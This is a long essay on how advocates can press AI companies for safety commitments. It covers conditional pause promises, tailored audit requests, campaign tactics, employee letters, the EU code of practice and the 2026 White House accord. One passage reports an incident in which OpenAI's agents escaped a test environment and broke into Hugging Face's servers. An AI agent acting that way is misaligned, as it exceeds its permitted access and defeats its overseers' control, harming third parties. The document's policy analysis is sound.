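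Trazzi had asked for a statement about what DeepMind would do, whereas Chang asked what Hassabis would advocate. Hassabis's answer, "I think so", therefore did not commit Google to anything. Wright called it a pretty easy thing to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree soon. It was also close to what Hassabis already thought. In February 2025, seven months before the strike, he had said that cooperation on AI "has to be international", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). Trazzi had judged his listener well, but a leader's agreement changes less the more closely the request matches what he already believes.

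Hassabis went somewhat further later in the year, but he still did not say the sentence Trazzi asked for. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his proposed standards body could slow the industry if needed. On September 12, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Hassabis said of Dario Amodei's proposal that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026).

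The organizers seem to have agreed, because they put Hassabis back on their list for a march in June 2026. In the announcement, Stop The AI Race first demanded that every chief executive "publicly commit" to a conditional pause, but ended by asking them, "would you pause?" An executive can answer that question with a prediction rather than a commitment. Anthropic used the word "expects" in its June essay, and Trazzi himself has argued that a chief executive who "expects" to pause has not committed to it.

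A promise to stop if others stop needs five terms:

- the *trigger*, or event that brings the promise into force
- the *parties* whose agreement or conduct counts
- the *verification*, or evidence that each party has stopped
- the *judge* who decides whether that evidence is good enough
- the *end*, or what allows work to resume

Most of these terms are missing from the demands and from the answer. The middle column uses the July 2026 wording that Sloan quotes.

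| Term | Trazzi's letter (2025) | Stop The AI Race (2026) | Hassabis at Davos (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rivals do the same | Rivals "credibly" do the same | Rivals are willing to pause |
| Parties | Major companies in the West and China | Every other major lab in the world | The whole world, on minimum standards |
| Verification | Missing | Auditors, in an earlier version | Missing |
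| Judge | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| End | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The condition that triggers a company's commitment is easy to get wrong. If three companies each promise to halt training once the other two have halted, all three can keep training forever without breaking their promises, because none has seen the others stop. If each instead promises to halt on a fixed date once the other two have signed the same text, then after all three have signed, any company still training on that date has broken its promise.

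Every party added to the list gains a veto. If each company independently had an 80 percent chance of signing, the chance that all of them would sign would be 41 percent with four companies and 13 percent with nine. Real decisions aren't independent, and one signature may encourage the next, but the lower odds for a longer list are a reason to name only companies that could take the lead during a pause.

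Verification may be the hardest term to supply. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development. One expert thought a deal could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear arms treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Hassabis's proposed standards body could be the judge. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a board with an independent majority and rules for all frontier models, whatever their country of origin. But Chinese companies might not accept an American-led judge. A commitment that ends after a fixed period is easier to check than one that ends when a goal is met, such as giving society time to adjust.

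A fuller version of the request might read:

> Google will not start any training run larger than its largest so far, beginning thirty days after OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all signed this statement. An inspection body that every signatory accepts will report monthly on whether each is complying. The halt will last six months, or until the body finds that a signatory has broken it.

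The inspection body would have to exist before anyone could sign. A chief executive also cannot say all this in an interview, and each extra term is another reason to refuse. Trazzi's single sentence was easier to repeat and to accept. An advocate could first ask the company for that sentence and a date by which it will publish its terms.

Critics of the hunger strike doubted that all the companies would ever stop unless the US government made them, so they would instead have asked Hassabis to call on governments to stop everyone. An outsider can check whether a company has sent such an appeal, and the company does not have to police its rivals.

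The Future of Life Institute's reviewers object to making a promise to pause depend in any way on competitors. They want a "genuine and unilateral red line". The disagreement shrinks if the conditional and unilateral promises cover different dangers. A company whose own model has crossed a danger threshold should not wait for its rivals, but a general slowdown achieves little unless they join. An advocate who asks for the conditional promise should state in the text that it does not replace the unilateral one.

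### One audit request for three companies

A request for an independent audit of the safety framework is worth tailoring because the gaps differ so much between companies. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in July 2026 that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on outside testing (Axios, *AI godfathers converge on regulations*, 2026). But a company that agrees to outside testing of its models may not accept an audit, which examines whether the company followed its own rules.

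Every company would receive the same core request:

> By September 30, 2027, an independent auditor will publish a report on whether the company followed its safety framework for every frontier model it released or used internally in the year ending June 30, 2027. The auditor will have no other business with the company, and its fee will not depend on its findings. The auditor will identify any rule too vague to audit and describe the subject of every passage the company removes from the report.

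The line about fees responds to the institute's finding that payments from developers limit the independence of outside testing. The deadline falls before Illinois begins to require audits in 2028, so each company would be doing early what it will probably have to do anyway. The opening and the first step would vary by company.

For *Anthropic*:

> Your framework already provides for outside audits, and Dario Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators at every frontier developer. A published audit would give your rivals a practice to copy. As a first step, please name the auditor by January 31 and publish the rules on what it may disclose.

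The praise can't go further than that because a reviewer found "no independent audit" of Anthropic's safety evaluations, even though the institute credited the company's framework with a commitment to outside audits. The request mainly adds a date and a public report. The first step concerns disclosure because Anthropic's redactions had kept METR's most informative evidence from the public.

For *Google DeepMind*, in a letter to Sundar Pichai with a copy to Hassabis:

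> Demis Hassabis has proposed that an outside body test frontier models before release. An audit would hold Google's own decisions to the same scientific standard. As a first step, please state by March 31 which person or committee can halt a release.

The request is addressed to Pichai because Hassabis cannot commit Google on his own. Its first step is based on the institute's complaint about unclear authority. An auditor cannot check whether the right person approved a release if nobody has said who that is.

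For *Meta*:

> Mark Zuckerberg has warned against leaving control of AI to a few companies and governments. An audit would let the public check Meta's safety decisions without trusting Meta or any rival, and would not restrict open weights. As a first step, please give the auditor your undisclosed danger thresholds by April 30.

Meta might find the common request easier to satisfy than the other companies would, because the institute's reviewers thought Meta's framework defined risks too narrowly. A company can fully comply with a weak rule, so the advocate should insist that the auditor identify vague rules, and should separately ask Meta to widen its list of risks. If Meta offers to accept the audit only without the passage on vague rules, the advocate should refuse, because Anthropic and Google would then have agreed to a stricter audit than Meta had.

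## Private persuasion, employee pressure and public campaigns

A company may refuse a request from a protester and accept the same request from a customer or one of its own researchers. So an advocate with an audit letter also has to decide who should deliver it and what to do if the company doesn't answer. The table gives a rough judgment of what each channel is good for.

| Channel | Who can use it | Firms it suits | Main cost | How failure shows |
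|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice, joint research | Experts the company trusts | Firms with safety staff who want help | Dependence on the company's goodwill | Friendly meetings but no dated promise |
| Employees | Current staff, sometimes former staff | Firms whose researchers are hard to replace | Jobs and careers | Silence or dismissals |
| Investors | Shareholders | Listed firms without a controlling founder | A wait of up to a year for each vote | A low vote, or no vote at all |
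| Customers | Large buyers | Firms that sell to businesses or governments | Possibly a change of supplier | The buyer renews without the term it asked for |
| Public grading | Groups with expert reviewers | Firms that compare themselves with rivals | Staff time every year | Firms improve documents but not practice |
| Protest and campaigns | Anyone | Firms with a public brand | Years of work, and some public goodwill | The company waits for attention to fade |
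| Lawsuits | People with a legal claim, attorneys general | Firms with a legal duty on the subject | Legal fees and delay | The court rejects the claim |

Cooperation and confrontation seem to change companies in different ways. Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025), in *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, compared companies that had collaborated with activists to companies that activists had attacked, for example through protests or lawsuits. The working paper, *Friend or Foe*, looked at climate change and matched both groups with similar companies that activists had left alone. Companies that were attacked applied for 7 percent more patents on the activists' issue the following year, generally in areas they already knew. Those that collaborated had 12 percent more novel patents.

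This evidence is indirect because patents measure what a company invents, while an advocate usually wants a promise. It still suggests using joint research when a request needs a new technique, such as a better way to monitor AI agents. Pressure may be enough when the company already knows how to do what the advocate wants.

Investors can influence a company even when they lose a vote. In 2011, activist shareholders asked McDonald's to replace its foam cups. Their resolution failed but won enough votes to get the company's attention, and McDonald's began using paper cups in its US restaurants within two years, according to Kellogg Insight. Shareholders could try the same at Microsoft or at Anthropic, which has sold shares to the public, but at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's own votes decide the result.

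Legal action suits a company that may be neglecting a formal duty. In 2025, former OpenAI employees filed a court brief accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, and several of them also signed an open letter against its restructuring. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round, so even a delay would have been expensive. The nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors, but the former employees were only some of the critics, so it is unclear how much they influenced that outcome.

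### Six campaigns and the case for consistency

Colorado State University, summarizing a study that one of its professors co-wrote, reports that public campaigns fail when activists keep changing their message or tactics, or are too aggressive or too passive. It also reports that companies with experience of activists are better at resisting them.

The study itself, *Toward a Theory of Activist-Driven Responsible Innovation* (Waldron, Navis and colleagues, 2022), examined six campaigns by four groups.

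| Group | Company | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainforest Action Network | Home Depot | No wood from old-growth forests | Won |
| Friends of the Earth | Home Depot | Garden products that are safe for bees | Won |
| Greenpeace | Trader Joe's | Fish caught without damaging marine ecosystems | Won |
| PETA | McDonald's | Better conditions for chickens | Won |
| Friends of the Earth | Ace Hardware | Garden products that are safe for bees | Lost |
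| PETA | Kentucky Fried Chicken | Better conditions for chickens | Lost |

The researchers analyzed 683 communications, including press releases, letters and news articles, and found that the winning campaigns made their arguments in a particular order. Activists began with *destabilizing* claims that the company's practice no longer met society's expectations. If the company resisted, they added *antagonizing* claims that refusing would damage its relations with customers, investors or regulators, and *fomenting* claims that rivals would gain by changing first. If it still resisted, they repeated the antagonizing claims until it gave in.

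The winners therefore changed their arguments too, but in a deliberate order. They ended with sustained attacks, so it is hard to tell what counts as a moderate tactic in the university's summary.

The researchers' own account contradicts the university's on how a company's past experience with activists affects its response. Waldron, Wetherbe and colleagues (2024) write in *What If Activists Target My Company?* that companies with more experience of activists were more likely to give in, and that activists needed fewer antagonizing claims the next time. Four of the five people who wrote this account also wrote the study, so it deserves more weight. It also fits McDonnell and colleagues' finding that companies become more receptive after responding to pressure by creating a report or a board committee. Home Depot resisted the Rainforest Action Network for a long time before giving in, and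 later gave in to Friends of the Earth as well.

In both accounts, centralized companies give in more easily because activists have only one leadership team to persuade. That would make most AI developers promising targets, though McDonald's gave in despite having thousands of franchised restaurants.

Six campaigns are too few to show how often the sequence works, especially since activists tend to play down their failures. Both losing campaigns followed a victory over a similar company, so advocates shouldn't assume that one company's agreement will lead to another's. The Rainforest Action Network had more success with banks.

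The study followed what activists told a single company over time, so it gives a reason to avoid changing a request halfway through a campaign, but no reason to avoid sending different letters to Google and Meta at the start. Michaël Trazzi's demand to Google DeepMind, which circulated in at least three versions, is closer to the kind of inconsistency that the study gives advocates reason to avoid. An advocate whose request is refused can change the argument or the messenger and leave the request as it was.

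Waldron and his coauthors also tell executives that activists rarely do a company serious harm and succeed mainly by making its leaders expect harm. When PETA campaigned against a Baltimore seafood restaurant for serving steamed crabs, the restaurant kept them on the menu and got more customers. A chief executive who knows this may wait to see how much harm an advocate can actually do.

### Would such campaigns work on AI companies?

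In 2023, some supporters of AI safety argued that the field should copy the campaigns of animal welfare groups, which had won about 3,000 new policies from food companies in a decade. They also cited pressure on Starbucks, which had probably sped up its participation in Fair Trade certification, and opponents of the death penalty, who had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections. AI safety already had policy experts and a few small protest groups, but it lacked professional organizations that would press particular companies month after month.

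A former animal welfare campaigner replied that a company gives in when fighting a campaign would cost at least as much as agreeing to its demands. Switching to cage-free eggs makes one ingredient somewhat more expensive for a food company, so even a medium-sized campaign could make agreeing cheaper. An AI developer that accepts a serious safeguard might fall behind its competitors, and nobody can put a limit on that cost.

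The defenders answered that the race also makes developers more vulnerable to pressure. If a few months' delay could make a company lose its lead, a campaign that threatens to slow it down has more leverage than one against a restaurant chain. The critic accepted the point and became less sure of the objection.

In the worked example of Baron and Diermeier's model, when rivalry doubles the cost of testing, the activist's best demand on the most receptive firm falls from 5 weeks to 1.25. To restore the 5-week demand, the activist would need to be able to inflict the same harm at about a fifth of the original cost. Rivalry might make developers that much more vulnerable, but so far there is little sign that campaigners can slow a developer down at all.

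Another reply was that AI differs from animal welfare because a catastrophe would also kill the people who run the companies, so advocates should appeal to their interest in survival rather than shame them. This may be a better way to open a conversation, but several leaders have said for years that AI could cause human extinction and have continued to build it. They evidently believe they wouldn't be safer if only their own company stopped.

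### The Midas Project's campaign against Cognition

Tyler Johnston worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, before founding The Midas Project. He chose Cognition, then worth $2 billion, as the new group's first major target. The group used a petition and social media posts to ask Cognition for a safety policy, and its volunteers emailed and called people who might influence the company.

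Johnston said Cognition was chosen because it made risky systems, was far behind on safety, and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal welfare groups had also started with small targets, persuading local restaurants to drop foie gras before taking on McDonald's.

One critic objected that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models, so the greatest dangers lay elsewhere. Johnston largely agreed, but wanted to build a reputation and a base of supporters before challenging the largest developers. However, a win against a smaller company might change very little.

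Another critic doubted that bad publicity could influence a company whose customers were other businesses, and thought AI companies worried more about regulation and losing staff. Johnston replied that animal welfare groups had done especially well with catering companies, because they could lose a contract worth millions if one university or hospital left. Advocates had also won 586 commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors. The critic conceded the point. For an AI company that sells mainly to businesses, this suggests taking the request to a few of its largest customers before trying to interest the public.

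The Midas Project said it would keep campaigning until it won. It is unclear whether Cognition ever published the policy, so the campaign is more useful as a guide to choosing a target than as evidence of whether the method works. The group later also began grading companies on the promises they made in Seoul, using a public tracker.

### How radical protest affects moderate groups

Some advocates hope that hunger strikes and blockades by more extreme groups will make their own requests look reasonable. When extreme groups change how much support moderate groups in the same movement receive, sociologists call this the *radical flank effect*. It can be positive, if the moderates look better by comparison, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement.

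Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). In the first, participants read about an animal rights group that either held peaceful demonstrations or blocked traffic, threw blood on delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence. The group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

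The figures are average support for the second group.

| First group's goal | First group peaceful | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Better conditions | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| End all use of animals | 5.12 | 5.17 |

Overall, radical tactics by the first group in the animal rights experiment raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second experiment, on climate groups, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a different scale. Each increase is small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, support for the radical group fell from 3.94 to 2.99, about four times as much as the moderates gained.

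The first group's goal had no significant effect on support for the moderates. Radical tactics may have helped the moderates mainly when both groups wanted similar things, though that difference in the table fell just short of statistical significance. PauseAI and Stop The AI Race ask for far more than most policy groups do, but mostly hold peaceful marches. On this evidence, they probably do little to make a request for an audit look moderate.

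Other experiments cast doubt on whether the effect exists. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes one in which a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a transport blockade or damage to infrastructure. Extreme actions reduced support for the group, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. The most extreme actions reduced them most, and a more moderate group did not benefit.

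*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes smaller studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, which found that extreme tactics hurt the activists' image but not the wider cause. The French study is much larger, so its findings deserve more weight, but the harm may also depend on the country and the kind of protest.

Simpson and his coauthors point out that their participants read about both groups within minutes, which makes a comparison that favors the moderates more likely. An executive who receives a measured letter during a week of protests is in a similar position. But these experiments all measured public opinion, and none tested whether a company becomes more willing to deal with moderates.

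*They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gained public support by distancing themselves from radical ones. An advocate meeting a company during a hunger strike could therefore say that the strikers act independently. This would also avoid promising a truce that the advocate cannot deliver.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Employees can see things that outsiders have to guess. On July 28, 2026, the day it appeared, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories.

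| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Google has many times more employees than Anthropic, so the gap in the share of staff who signed is even wider than it appears from these figures. An advocate would find some allies inside Google or Meta, including senior employees, but could not claim to speak for the workforce.

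Some executives signed the letter, including Dario Amodei and several co-founders at Anthropic, the chief scientist and chief research officer at OpenAI, Meta's chief scientist for AI, and Google's vice president for AI safety. Signing was easy because the letter appealed to the US government and did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one.

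The letter therefore produced an unusual public agreement between rivals, but no commitment from any of them. In September the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace. The letter may have made that easier, as may the alarm over a security breach at OpenAI that same July.

Almost a quarter of the 1,134 signatories (267) withheld their names, which is striking because their executives had endorsed the letter. Some may simply value their privacy, but a request aimed at their employer would presumably frighten more of the signatories.

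OpenAI insiders had made a similar request in June 2024, when they called for whistleblower protections. The company agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to two measures it already had, an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Two years later, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three dismissed researchers who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the same committee. Wang had signed the July letter and, according to the researchers, had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular.

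The dispute partly concerns the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

By October 1, OpenAI had dismissed all three. It told CBS News that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say what the information was or who had received it.

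The researchers give a different account of the firings. Korbak said the company told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers say he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired him, Korbak and Wang for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source of a leak to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time.

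Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has withheld the details that would support its account, possibly for good reasons, and the researchers are describing their own conduct. Both accounts may also be partly true. If a company begins to enforce a written policy that staff had routinely ignored with their managers' approval, employees who relied on the old practice would feel betrayed, and the company could still truthfully say that they broke the rules.

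The researchers worry most about the effect on their former colleagues, who no longer know what they may say. That effect depends on why staff believe the researchers were dismissed, whatever the true reason. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, up from 330 on the first day. If far fewer sign the next such letter, that would be some evidence that the dismissals discouraged staff from speaking out.

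Without taking a side in the dispute, advocates could ask OpenAI to publish a rule on what employees may share with outside evaluators, who must approve disclosures and how quickly they must decide. The company says it wants sensitive information handled properly, and the researchers asked for clear procedures, so the rule would serve both. Other developers that give outside evaluators access could adopt it before they have a similar dispute. Until a company has such a rule, advocates should avoid asking its employees for anything confidential, since the employees would bear the consequences.

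### Access and independence

Korbak's role shows how much outside evaluators depend on people inside the company. METR could investigate the breach because OpenAI gave it access and someone to talk to. An adviser who relies on such access has a reason to soften criticism, since the company can refuse access next time. The company can also cite the relationship as proof that it takes safety seriously, even if it ignores the advice.

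Groups without access to a company can speak freely but know less about what it does. The Midas Project knew that Cognition had published nothing about testing its agent for dangers, but could not tell whether the company had done such testing. If Cognition was testing carefully in private, the campaign would have raised doubts about its safety when it had only failed to disclose its tests.

One reply is that different groups can do the two jobs. In animal welfare, Compassion in World Farming works closely with food companies, while The Humane League is willing to campaign against them. A company that wants to end a campaign can then get help from a group that knows how to make the change. The study of patents gives this arrangement some indirect support, since confrontation and cooperation produced different kinds of innovation.

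When some groups advise a company privately and others campaign publicly, the company may treat the advisers' approval as permission to ignore everyone else, and the advisers may be reluctant to correct it. They can reduce that risk by refusing payment from the company and agreeing on what they may publish before they start. They still cannot share confidential findings with the campaigners, so the campaigners will sometimes press a company on the wrong problem.

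## Separate commitments or one standard for every company

The audit letters to Anthropic, Google and Meta differed only in the opening and the first step. An advocate could instead ask each company for the most it might accept, or send every company the same text and refuse to change it.

Separate requests let an advocate ask each company for as much as it will accept. A text that every company must sign can include only what the least willing one will accept, so the advocate loses whatever the others would have added. Separate requests can also reflect the different risks that companies pose. Open models cannot be recalled once released, so their developer needs to run its most thorough tests before release. A developer that uses its strongest model in its own research for months needs those tests earlier. And when one company adopts a policy first, the others can see that it is workable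 and copy it.

Supporters of a single standard reply that outsiders can compare companies' promises only if they are made in the same terms. A common text also removes much of the penalty for agreeing readily, because early signers give up no more than late ones. The most reluctant company can sign or refuse, but it cannot hold out for its own terms.

Suppose four companies would accept at most 8, 5, 4 and 1 weeks of outside testing before each release.

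| Approach | A | B | C | D | Total weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests, each at the company's limit | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 18 |
| One voluntary standard of 4 weeks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Separate requests, but all insist on D's terms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A law requiring 4 weeks | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Four weeks is the best single voluntary standard here. At five weeks C drops out and the total falls to 10, and at one week everyone signs but the total is only 4. Separate requests do better than any of these standards if each company considers only its own costs. They do much worse than the four-week standard if each company can point to the easiest terms anyone got. AI companies can easily compare terms, so the outcome in the third row is a real danger.

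If a catastrophe is most likely to come from the least careful developer, the lowest number in each row matters more than the total, and only the law does well on that measure.

### How Anthropic's framework spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. The company borrowed the policy's graded levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause training if it could not put a level's protections in place in time. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the deadline they had accepted in Seoul.

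OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted Anthropic's idea within eight months, before any joint pledge required it. They were also influenced by the British government, which had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. The later companies acted only when a common deadline arrived. Supporters of tailoring can fairly say that one willing company produced the template, but it took a uniform request to get it widely adopted.

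The copies kept the if-then form better than they kept the substance. Several of the frameworks METR compared left out conditions for halting development, which had been the most demanding part of Anthropic's original. Thresholds changed as well. Meta's first version reserved its highest risk rating for a model that would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe, which is much harder to establish than that a model would help significantly. (Anthropic has since weakened its own promise to pause, so some copies may now be closer to the original than they were.)

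A company that copies a policy will naturally leave out the demanding parts. An advocate who hopes rivals will copy the first adopter's policy should therefore say in advance which clauses a copy needs, and count a rival as having adopted the policy only if it includes them.

### Who signed the EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code, written by independent experts, that companies can follow to show they comply. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern every provider, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few with the most advanced models. Every company received the same text, but could sign one chapter without the others.

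The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

The Commission offered companies that signed the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies signed the same code despite having quite different opinions of it. Anthropic said the code promoted transparency and accountability, which it already supported. Google signed while warning that the law and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

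xAI explained its partial signature in a statement that Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* quotes. It supported the safety chapter, but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". The safety chapter was the part that safety advocates cared about most, so dividing the code saved a signature they wanted. It didn't show that xAI could carry out the chapter, given the large gaps that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later found in its testing.

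Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews (2025). The first complaint seems odd, since the Commission was offering signatories more certainty. But if Kaplan was right that the code went beyond the act, signatories would be taking on duties that other companies did not have. Meta has accepted at least one other European code. *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* (De Biase, 2026) reports that it accepted one on labeling AI-generated content in August 2026. More than 180 organizations had signed a code on transparency by then, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

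Meta could still follow xAI and sign the safety chapter alone. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives no deadline for signing, and a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Meta's refusal therefore did not free it from the underlying duties, whereas refusing a purely voluntary standard would have. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's global turnover.

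The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The accusation had some merit, because few companies will treat a code as optional when not signing means arguing with a regulator about each duty separately. Advocates without a law to back them are unlikely to get 21 signatures for a text of similar length.

### The standards body and the White House accord

American companies have tried to write a common standard themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to Demis Hassabis's July essay proposing a standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Dario Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate their testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working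 to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with the other two.

By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three tasks for it: setting standards for tests before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that the body would specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. That could settle much of the choice between separate and uniform promises, because companies could keep their own commitments while a word such as "audit" would mean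 the same thing in each.

The three companies had not said what the body could do to a member that broke its rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behavior unless someone also requires the companies to fix what the testers find. The working group had not decided who could join the body, or whether the body would run tests itself or leave them to the Commerce Department's testing center.

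The companies originally wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed the plan, and it stalled. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against a standards body. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more.

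Zuckerberg also became the main author of an alternative. He discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on September 29, according to *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). Huang helped gather support. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page accord. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

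Duball summarizes the terms in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking. They also promised outside assessments and an independent board committee to review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contained no penalties and, at first, no dates.

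Here a company that had refused the EU code and opposed the standards body wrote the terms for everyone, although a uniform text is supposed to prevent the most reluctant company from bargaining for its own terms. Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which fairly describes both its appeal and its weakness. Meta and xAI both signed it, though neither had accepted the whole EU code.

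The accord also became more specific over time. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Semafor reported that the companies had not yet fully defined the "key areas" their controls would monitor. The companies will therefore hire auditors before the standards are due, and an advocate who wants to influence what the auditors examine has only a few weeks.

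Meanwhile, the number of joint pledges keeps growing. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, had drafted after a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes their aim as a "human-centred approach". Microsoft had stayed out of the White House accord. When companies can choose among several joint pledges, their commitments become harder to compare, which weakens the main argument for having a joint pledge.

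### Do company policies draw effort away from law?

Some critics who want stronger AI safety rules object to both approaches. They argued in 2024 that leading developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power who expect profits, so a company will drop any safety policy that becomes expensive enough, and outsiders can do little to stop it. Meta had published no safety framework at that point, and its AI business did not seem to suffer.

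Their more original objection was to using company policies as drafts for legislation. Lawmakers who start from a framework begin with ideas that companies already find tolerable, and may never consider others. Discussion of frameworks can also lead legislators to think that somebody is already handling the problem. It also draws people who understand AI policy into companies, where they cannot propose rules that would hurt their employer. On this view, advocates should spend less time asking companies for better policies and more time scrutinizing how those companies lobby.

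Defenders of voluntary commitments can argue that they made later rules easier to adopt. California's law and the EU code both call for safety frameworks from developers, documents that companies had been writing since 2023. Legislators could see examples, and companies could hardly call the requirement impossible. The December bills in Congress show the same pattern. Amodei had proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, and the SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators there, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The act would also let the government's testing center require limits on how quickly capabilities grow.

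This history also partly supports the critics. California lets each company write most of its own framework, which is the kind of law they expected. The administration preferred the White House accord to legislation, which fits their fear of delay. But three serious bills were before Congress within about two months, so the accord did not prevent lawmakers from acting, though they might have acted sooner without it.

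A useful check is whether a company supports a law that would make its rivals do what it has promised. OpenAI backed the original FRONTIER Act in September 2026, when the bill would have required developers to accept embedded outside evaluators. The revised bill is the least prescriptive of the three bills and sets no binding federal safety standards, so OpenAI's position on the stricter SAFE AI Act would be more informative.

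### Smaller companies and competition law

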